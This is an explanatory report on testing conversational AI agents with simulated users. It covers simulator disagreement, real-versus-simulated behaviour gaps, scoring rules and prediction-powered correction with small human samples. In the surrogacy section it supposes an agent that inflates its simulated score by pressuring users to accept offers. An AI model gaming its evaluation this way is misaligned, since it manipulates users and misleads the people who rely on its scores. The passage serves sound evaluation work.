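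Differences were only slightly more accurate than levels, with an average error of 16.6 points instead of 19.9. The gain was small because the part that varies by country, about 21% of the variance, enters a difference twice. If the two countries' errors are unrelated, 58 units of variance in a level become 2 × 21 = 42 in a difference. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it should shrink by about 15%, close to the 17% observed.

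Human answers from some countries can reveal the constant part of the error. For each question and option, Zerhoudi calculated the average error in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five. The average error in those five fell from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Subtracting the errors of unrelated questions instead raised it to 24.6 points, so the improvement didn't come from simply making an adjustment.

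This is good evidence that the models share a constant error, but weaker evidence that this error explains the table's first row. If it did, removing it from the levels should have made disagreement predict the remaining errors better. The figure for levels hardly changed, from 0.72 to 0.71, although an imperfect correction may have hidden some improvement.

Disagreement among simulated users is more useful for deciding what to check first than for deciding what to trust. Among differences with a conclusive result, 63.7% were invalid. If people had checked the 20% with the most disagreement, 54.8% of the rest would still have been invalid.

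### From countries to agents

When a developer applies this result to agents instead of countries, a shared error cancels in the comparison only if it is about the same for both agents. If it isn't, the comparison is wrong even if all the simulators agree.

Survey answers are a favourable case because people in every country get the same question and nobody has to react to a previous answer. In a conversation, the agent's behaviour determines which situations the simulated user faces, so an error such as excessive patience can help one agent more than another. Zerhoudi also points to a study of conversational search in which a simulated user overstated how well the system did on turns where real users found little, an error that raises the weaker system's score more.

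The simulated user may also treat agents differently for no good reason. When Hengguang Zhou and colleagues told simulated users to favour a chosen agent, the agents' scores and ranks changed. If several language models preferred the same agent's style, they would agree on a biased comparison.

Disagreement can also only serve as a warning if it is larger where the error is larger, and developers would need to check that this holds for conversations. Zerhoudi tried this with dialogues in which one person persuades another to donate to charity. All the simulators overstated engagement, so uniformly that Zerhoudi could not test whether disagreement signals error. Differences were again more accurate than levels, but Zerhoudi describes this analysis as exploratory.

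### How alike 24 simulators are

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compares whole populations of simulated users with real ones. The method works as follows:

1. Take real chatbot conversations about coding or writing, and have each simulator pursue the same goals with one fixed assistant.
2. Have a language model describe the user's behaviour in each conversation. The description covers requests, responses, background information, style and two standard classifications of what each message does.
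3. Turn each description into a vector, so that similar behaviour gives nearby vectors, and sort the vectors into 500 clusters.
4. Compare the shares of real and simulated conversations in each cluster, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 if the shares are identical and rises as they overlap less.

Fifteen people checked the clusters by trying to pick the odd one out of sets of three descriptions, two of which came from the same cluster. They succeeded 86.7% of the time.

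The divergence between two groups of real users with similar goals was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Of the 24 simulators, the closest to real users were Gemini 3.1 Pro for coding, with a divergence of 0.246, and UserLM-8b for writing, with 0.411, though UserLM-8b's training data overlap with the test. Gemini's simulated coders were too enthusiastic and thankful, and too rarely terse or commanding.

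Many simulators were much closer to one another than to people. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10. A team that picked such a pair might take their agreement as confirmation, although both simulators are far from real users.

The researchers then mixed pairs of simulators by choosing one at random for each conversation. This can help if each supplies behaviour that the other lacks:

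| Pair, coding | First alone | Second alone | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.246 | 0.248 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 4 31B and UserLM-8b | 0.297 | 0.349 | 0.270 |
| Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.297 | 0.427 | 0.346 |

A mixture's divergence from a fixed population can't exceed the average divergence of its two simulators, so beating that average proves little. The first two mixtures also beat the better simulator in their pair, but the third didn't. Even the best mixture's divergence was far above the 0.028 for real users, and mixing can't add a behaviour that neither simulator shows.

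A more realistic mix of behaviour may also give a less accurate score, though this study didn't test that. In Kantharuban and Mueller's τ-bench data, the success rate was 61% with people and 70% with GPT 5.4 Mini alone. An equal mixture of GPT 5.4 Mini and UserLM-8b would give 46%, which is further from the rate with people.

### An average or the lowest score

When simulators disagree, a team still has to choose an agent. It can weight each simulator by its plausibility and average the scores, or it can judge each agent by its lowest score with any plausible simulator:

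average score = Σ_k w_k × S_k

worst-case score = the smallest S_k

Here S_k is the agent's score with simulator k, and the weights w_k add up to 1. In this invented example, the two rules choose different agents:

| Simulated user | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 60% | 85% | 74% |
| Hesitant | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Impatient | 10% | 30% | 62% |
| **Average score** | | **75%** | **71.6%** |
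| **Worst-case score** | | **30%** | **62%** |

The average uses all the results, but it depends on the weights, and a larger share of impatient users could put agent B ahead. If the simulators are different guesses about the same customers rather than models of different customer groups, each weight is the probability that a guess is right, and the team has to judge those probabilities.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, argue for averaging over several simulators when data are scarce. They refit a simulator to resampled versions of a small data set, then choose the learning algorithm with the best average result. In a simple problem with two options and random rewards, this led to better choices than relying on a single fitted simulator. Averaging favoured algorithms that experiment more, and experimenting too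 little did much more harm than experimenting too much. However, they assume that the data come from the same environment in which the algorithm will run, so the differences between the refitted simulators reflect only the small sample and vanish as the data grow. Refitting a simulated user this way wouldn't reveal that the underlying model is too polite.

The worst-case rule needs no weights. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets out the theory behind it, in which a decision-maker seeks the best guaranteed result over a set of possible environments. The rule suits a company that must serve every group of customers acceptably. Its drawback in the example is that agent B does worse than A with the patient users, who may be 60% of customers. One broken simulator can also decide the outcome, because adding a simulator can lower the worst-case score but never raise it.

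The rule becomes even stricter if it assumes the worst reaction at each turn separately. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) criticises this as overly conservative, because the worst cases at different steps may be incompatible. For instance, a simulated customer might distrust the agent's first message, accept a bad offer in the second and leave angrily at the third, which no plausible person would do. Taking the lowest score over complete, consistent simulators avoids such incompatible combinations.

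*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), a paper on models that judge an AI system's answers, also tests a compromise that subtracts a multiple λ of the variance from the average. With the weights in the table and scores written as fractions, agent A leads by 0.723 to 0.715 if λ is 1, but B leads by 0.713 to 0.696 if λ is 2. The team would have to decide how much to penalise disagreement. According to the same paper, using the lowest score protects against overestimates only if at least one model doesn't overestimate. If every simulated user is too agreeable, neither using the lowest score nor subtracting the variance removes the shared error.

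### Unpredictable users or an ignorant model

Suppose two simulators each accept an offer half the time. Their average acceptance rate is 50%, the same as if one always accepted and the other never did. Both simulators in the first case predict that customers' responses vary, while those in the second make opposite predictions. The average doesn't show this difference, so a team should report the variation within each simulator separately from the disagreement between them.

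Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mirroring Users*, try to make a similar distinction with a single model. Their simulator sees a person's history and a list of recommended items, such as films or books, and predicts which one the person will choose. A language model first writes ten possible accounts of the decision, covering what prompted it, which features mattered and how the person weighed them. The uncertainty then splits in two:

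H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + average over C of H(Y | X, C)

X is the situation, Y is the choice, and C is one of the written accounts. H is entropy, which is 0 when the choice is certain and 1 bit when two items are equally likely. The middle term, the mutual information, measures how much the prediction depends on the account, and Wei and colleagues treat it as ambiguity about the user. They attribute the last term to the model's limitations.

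For example, suppose that in half the accounts the person wants to laugh, which makes a comedy 95% likely, while the other half make a drama 95% likely. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which about 0.71 is ambiguity about the user and 0.29 is the model's ignorance. If every account left the choice at 50–50, the whole bit would count as the model's ignorance. That may be a mistake, since the person might be undecided. The model could also be confidently wrong under every account, and both terms would then be close to zero.

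Wei and colleagues used the split to select training data, not to score agents. They trained a small model on situations in which it was much less certain than a larger one. Across seven datasets, its accuracy at picking which of five items a person had really chosen rose from 22.7% to 55.0%. Training on randomly selected situations with written accounts gave 53.9%, so measuring uncertainty added only about one point. It added 2.6 points on news articles, where people had really seen the lists.

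They also discarded recorded choices that none of the accounts predicted, because these might be accidental clicks. Some may have been deliberate but out of character, and a simulator trained without them could be more predictable than the people it imitates.

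## Correcting simulated scores with a small human sample

Tests with several different simulated users can all give a score that is 10 points too high. To find such an error, a team has to let real people talk to the agent, but only on some of the tasks. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the simulator's average error from a small random sample of tasks and subtracts it from the score.

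### The plain correction

A team draws tasks at random from its pool and has the simulated user attempt all of them. It then picks a few of these tasks at random and has people attempt them with the same agent. Let F be the simulated result on a task and Y the human result, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. With n paired tasks and N tasks that only the simulated user attempted:

corrected score = average F on the N tasks + average of (Y − F) on the n paired tasks

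Suppose the team draws 2,100 tasks and gives 100 of them to people. The agent succeeds on 78% of the other 2,000 tasks in simulation. On the 100 paired tasks, it succeeds 77% of the time with the simulated user and 62% with people. The corrected score is 0.78 + (0.62 − 0.77) = 0.63.

This correction is right on average however bad the simulator is, because any error that inflates F on the 2,000 tasks also inflates it on the 100, where the formula subtracts it. The precision of the result is another matter:

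variance = Var(Y − F) / n + Var(F) / N

Suppose the agent succeeds with both the person and the simulated user on 55 of the paired tasks. It then succeeds only with the person on 7 and only with the simulated user on 22. The variance of Y − F is 0.29 − 0.15² = 0.2675, and the standard error of the corrected score is:

√(0.2675 / 100 + 0.1716 / 2,000) ≈ 0.053

The 100 human results alone have a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) ≈ 0.049. The team would have had a more precise estimate without the simulator.

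An untuned correction of this kind can also raise the variance with real data. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to predict how 600 people would respond in each of two experiments on opt-in and opt-out choices. The untuned correction raised the variance by 36% in the organ donation experiment, where the correlation between predictions and answers was about 0.13, and by 8% in the green energy experiment, where the correlation was about 0.37.

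### The tuned correction

A version called PPI++ gives the simulator a weight, λ:

tuned score = average Y + λ × (average F on the N tasks − average F on the n paired tasks)

If λ is 0, the simulator has no influence, and if λ is 1, this is the plain correction. The variance is lowest when:

λ = Cov(Y, F) / [Var(F) × (1 + n/N)]

In the example, the covariance is 0.55 − 0.62 × 0.77 = 0.0726, so λ is about 0.39. The tuned score is 0.62 + 0.39 × 0.01, or about 62.4%, with a standard error of 0.046 and a 95% interval from 53.5% to 71.3%. The interval from people alone runs from 52.5% to 71.5%, so adding 2,000 simulated conversations reduces the margin of error from 9.5 points to 8.9.

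With a large enough sample, the tuned version is at least as precise as an estimate from people alone. In a small sample, the estimate of λ is uncertain, and the advantage can disappear.

### Why a realistic average saves little

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between human and simulated results on the same tasks. The effective sample size is the number of human conversations that would give the same precision without a simulator:

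effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

In the example, ρ is about 0.36, so the 100 human conversations combined with simulation give about as precise an estimate as 114 human conversations alone. The table shows the most that unlimited simulation could add.

| Correlation | What 100 human conversations are worth | Human conversations needed to match 100 without a simulator |
|---|---|---|
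| 0.13 | 102 | 98 |
| 0.36 | 115 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 75 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 51 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 19 |

A simulator reduces the number of human trials needed when its results correlate with human results across tasks, even if its average success rate is wrong. A simulator that is 15 points too generous can save many trials if agents tend to fail on the same tasks with simulated users as with people. If agents succeed with 62% of simulated users and 62% of people, but on unrelated tasks, the correlation is zero and the simulator saves no trials.

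*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found this problem with digital twins, which are language models that predict a particular person's answers from that person's earlier ones. Each twin had more than 500 earlier answers to draw on. Across 12 behavioural studies, the twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer information didn't reliably reduce the number of human participants needed.

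The τ-bench conversations that Kantharuban and Mueller analysed allow a rough estimate of how much simulated customers add to a human sample. With GPT 5.4 Mini on the standard prompt, the success rates and the F1 score for individual outcomes imply a correlation of about 0.13 between simulated and human outcomes, which would make 100 human conversations as informative as 102. For CUE with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the correlation would be about 0.26 if its copies of individual people succeeded as often as its newly sampled users, making 100 human conversations as informative as 107.

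In studies of human behaviour, too, adding model predictions often reduces the amount of human data needed only slightly. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. In two large surveys, the gain was no more than 14%. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to estimate the model's error would be just as satisfied with the human data alone.

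Running the simulated user several times on each task cheaply raises the correlation, because luck affects an average of ten runs much less than a single run. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) suggest in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* that 5 to 10 runs can make a substantial difference. In the example, if luck causes half the variance of a single run, averaging ten runs raises the correlation from 0.36 to 0.48. The 100 human conversations are then worth 128 instead of 114.

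A team can estimate how many human conversations the simulator will save before paying for the full human sample. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025), which corrects the verdicts of model judges, estimates the saving from a small set of paired judgments. But if 50 pairs show a correlation of 0.36, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, so the simulator might save between 1% and a third of the human conversations.

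### Choosing tasks for people

A simple random sample of tasks is the easiest to defend, but a team can often get a better estimate by first dividing the tasks into groups, or strata, such as easy and hard. The team then picks tasks at random within each group, corrects each group's score separately, and averages the corrected scores, weighting each by its group's share of the task pool.

The weights are essential. Suppose hard tasks make up 20% of the pool but half of the human conversations, and the agent succeeds with people on 30% of the hard tasks and 70% of the rest. The unweighted average is 50%. Weighting each group by its share of the pool gives the correct average, 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 70% = 62%.

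Difficulty is a sensible basis for the groups because the simulator's error can change with it, as it did in *Lost in Simulation*.

GLIDE, a free Python library from the company Emerton Data, automates both the choice of cases and the correction. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) describes two ways to divide a human sample among groups. The simpler way is in proportion to each group's size. The other, Neyman allocation, multiplies each group's size by the standard deviation of its automatic results, so groups with more varied results get a larger share of the sample.

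Neyman allocation could badly misallocate the human sample if it uses standard deviations from simulated scores. If the agent fails every task in a group in simulation, the standard deviation is zero and the formula assigns no people to that group. Yet in *Lost in Simulation*, the agent succeeded with 31% of people on such tasks. A team that groups tasks by simulated difficulty should therefore set a minimum number of people for each group.

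GLIDE can also give each case its own probability π of going to a person, with higher probabilities where the automatic result is less certain. For simulated users, disagreement among several simulators could serve as the signal, since Zerhoudi found it useful for deciding what to check first. The correction then becomes:

score = average over all tasks of [F + (Y − F)/π if a person attempted the task, otherwise F]

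Every task needs a chance above zero of being chosen. If the chance is very small, a few results can change the score a lot, because a task with a 5% chance counts 20 times when it is chosen.

Martinon and colleagues tested these options on R-Judge, a collection of 568 conversations between users and agents that experts had labelled as safe or risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 65.5% of them risky, while the experts judged 52.5% risky. The correlation between the two sets of verdicts was 0.59. The researchers repeatedly hid all but 100 of the expert labels and estimated the experts' rate:

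| Method | What 100 expert labels were worth | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 100 | 16.4 points |
| Tuned correction, random choice | 143 | 13.7 points |
| More labels where the judge was unsure | 148 | 13.5 points |
| Groups by type of application | 157 | 13.1 points |

The judge's verdicts alone gave an interval only 6.6 points wide, but it almost never contained the true value. Sorting the conversations by application is simpler than using the judge's confidence and worked at least as well.

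As a rule of thumb, GLIDE's standard intervals need at least 50 human labels, or 50 per group with stratified sampling. For smaller samples, the library estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data.

### Using several simulators

A team may have a cheap simulated user, an expensive one and enough money to test with a few people. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide a budget among such sources. In one arrangement, people attempt 100 tasks, the expensive simulator attempts 1,000 more and the cheap one 20,000 more. The cheap simulator's results make the estimate of the expensive simulator's average more precise, which makes the estimate for people more precise. In tests with model judges, the method relied on cheap judges when the budget was small and added better ones as the budget grew. The method can also estimate the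 difference between two scores.

A second simulated user adds little if its results are similar to the first's. If two simulated users' results each correlate at 0.36 with people's and at 0.8 with each other, using both reduces the number of human conversations needed by 14%, compared with 13% for one. If they correlated with each other at only 0.2, the reduction would be 22%. An error they share doesn't bias the corrected score, because the human sample removes it.

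### No published test with simulated users

As of December 2026, no published study appears to use PPI to correct the scores of conversational agents tested with simulated users. Most uses of PPI in AI evaluation correct scores from a model that judges finished outputs. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) comes closer, because it uses simulated personas to reduce the number of people needed to compare two versions of a product.

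The closest test with an interactive simulator involves robots. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, recreated physical set-ups in a physics simulator and ran a random selection of them on real robots. The simulations reduced the number of real trials needed for a similar margin of error by 20 to 25%, although in one example the simulator was too inaccurate to help. A physics simulator may well match a real table and cup more closely than a language model matches a real customer, so a team using simulated users shouldn't expect the same reduction.

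### What the human sample must look like

The correction makes no assumption about the simulator's accuracy, but it depends heavily on how the team collects the human sample.

**Random choice.** The tasks that people attempt must represent the pool. If participants can skip tasks that look tedious, the correction applies only to the tasks they attempt. The team must also keep failed conversations. If the agent fails with 38 of 100 people and the team discards the conversations of 10 who gave up, human success appears to be 62 out of 90, or 69%, instead of 62%. If each participant attempts several tasks, the interval must also account for the tendency of one person's results to be alike.

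People and simulated users need to talk to the same agent, with the same model, prompt and tools. If the developer updates the agent halfway through the human study, the human scores will combine results from two different agents.

The corrected score describes people like those in the human sample. In *Lost in Simulation*, the agent's success rate was 11 points higher with speakers of Standard American English than with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A sample from only the first group would produce a score 11 points too high for the second, and the confidence interval would not reflect that error. If the team knows its customer mix, it can weight the participants to match, but weighting doesn't correct for differences between paid role-players and customers with their own money at stake.

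**The correction needs human conversations that were not used to build the simulator.** A simulator trained or tuned on the same 100 conversations will match them better than it matches new ones, so the measured error and the correction will both be too small.

### Why the correction may not fit the next agent

A team that measures a 15-point error for one agent may want to subtract 15 points from the next agent's simulated score. Persson and colleagues at Spotify examine when this kind of reasoning is valid for A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product and compares the results. They treat a simulated result as a surrogate, a term from medicine for a measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for the outcome of interest, such as a stroke.

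Their method uses a human sample to learn a calibration function, which gives the expected human result for each simulated result. In the example, the agent succeeded with people on 55 of the 77 tasks where it succeeded in simulation (71%) and on 7 of the other 23 (30%). To apply these percentages to a new agent, the team needs two assumptions:

- **Surrogacy:** once we know the simulated result and the relevant facts about the user and task, knowing which agent produced it tells us nothing more about the human result.
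- **Comparability:** the relation between simulated and human results is the same in the human sample as in the new simulations.

Suppose a new agent succeeds in 88% of simulated conversations. Subtracting 15 points gives a predicted success rate of 73% with people. The calibration function gives 0.88 × 71% + 0.12 × 30%, or about 66%. Both predictions are higher than the old agent's 62%.

But suppose the new agent gained its extra successes by pressing users to accept, which works on simulated users more often than on people. If only 55% of its simulated successes are also successes with people, its real score is 0.88 × 55% + 0.12 × 30%, or about 52%. It is worse than the old agent, but neither correction reveals this. Surrogacy has failed because the chance that a simulated success is also a success with people now depends on the agent. This failure is especially likely when an agent is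 trained on the simulator.

A team with human results for several earlier agents can test the surrogacy assumption. It fits the calibration function on some of the data and checks, for each agent, whether the average prediction matches the human results in the remaining data. A clear mismatch refutes surrogacy, but a match doesn't show that surrogacy will hold for an agent that behaves in a new way. As Persson and colleagues point out, the assumptions are hardest to justify for new kinds of changes, where simulation would be most useful.

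In their test on real data, calibration brought the simulated effect closer to the real one but still understated it. The news site Upworthy had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. In 417 of these experiments, one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Questions lowered the share of visitors who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's predictions implied a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. The two most flexible calibration methods raised the estimated drop to 0.079 and 0.072 points.

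Persson and colleagues conclude that these methods close the gap, but the methods recovered only 68% and 62% of the effect. The remaining difference could be chance. The calibration also learned from human clicks on other headlines in the same collection, some of them questions, so this test was easier than predicting the effect of something new.

Changing the agent may also change the simulated users. According to *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), a language model playing a user fills in traits that the prompt leaves open, and what it fills in can depend on which agent is being tested. For example, an agent that uses technical terms might lead the model to play a more expert customer, so two agents could face different customers even with identical prompts. The paper recommends checking outcomes that the agent can't affect. A team could ask each simulated customer how often they flew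 last year, and if the answers differed between agents, that would be a warning that the customers differed too. Stating the relevant traits in the prompt reduced the problem substantially.

Behavioural researchers often show that a model matches people in one study and then trust it in a related one, which is similar to reusing an old correction. Hullman and colleagues consider this useful for exploration, such as choosing which ideas to test with people, but not for confirming a result. Even a highly accurate model can bias a comparison between groups if its errors differ from one group to the other. In one demonstration they cite, labels that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by about 30%, and the estimate's 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

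A new agent therefore needs its own human sample if the team wants to make a claim about real users. Persson and colleagues suggest choosing the size by weighing its cost against the risk of a wrong decision:

expected cost = people's conversations × cost of each + probability of a wrong decision × cost of that decision

Suppose each human conversation costs $5, and a score that is off by more than 10 points would lead to a decision that costs $50,000. If 62% of conversations succeed, the expected total cost using people alone is about $7,500 with 50 conversations, $2,500 with 100, $1,200 with 200 and $1,500 with 300, so about 200 would be a reasonable choice. A team might need fewer for a minor change to a well-tested agent, and more for an agent that behaves very differently.

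### What to report

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks. The set should cover every domain and include both easy and hard tasks. The study also advises researchers to describe the participants and to say whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions held with people. Combined with the requirements of PPI, this gives the following list:

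| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Simulated user | Model and version, full prompt, number of tasks and runs per task |
| Agent | Model and version, prompt and tools, and whether it was trained on this simulator |
| Human sample | Number of people and conversations, how the team recruited them and chose their tasks, and any conversations it discarded |
| Scores | Simulated score, human score and corrected score, with a 95% interval for the corrected one |
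| Usefulness of the simulator | Correlation with human results, λ and effective sample size |
| Comparison | Each agent's rank in simulation and with people, and the interval for the difference |

In the worked example, the scores would be 78% in simulation, 62% with people and 62.4% after correction (53.5% to 71.3%). Publishing all three lets readers see how large the simulator's error was and how little the simulations added to the human results.

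Ranking two agents requires a confidence interval on the difference between their scores. If each corrected score is as uncertain as the one in the example, and their errors are independent, the margin on the difference is about 13 points. An agent that leads by 5 points in simulation and 3 points with people has kept its rank, but the human sample is too small to confirm that it is better. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 640 human conversations per agent with this simulator, compared with about 720 without it.
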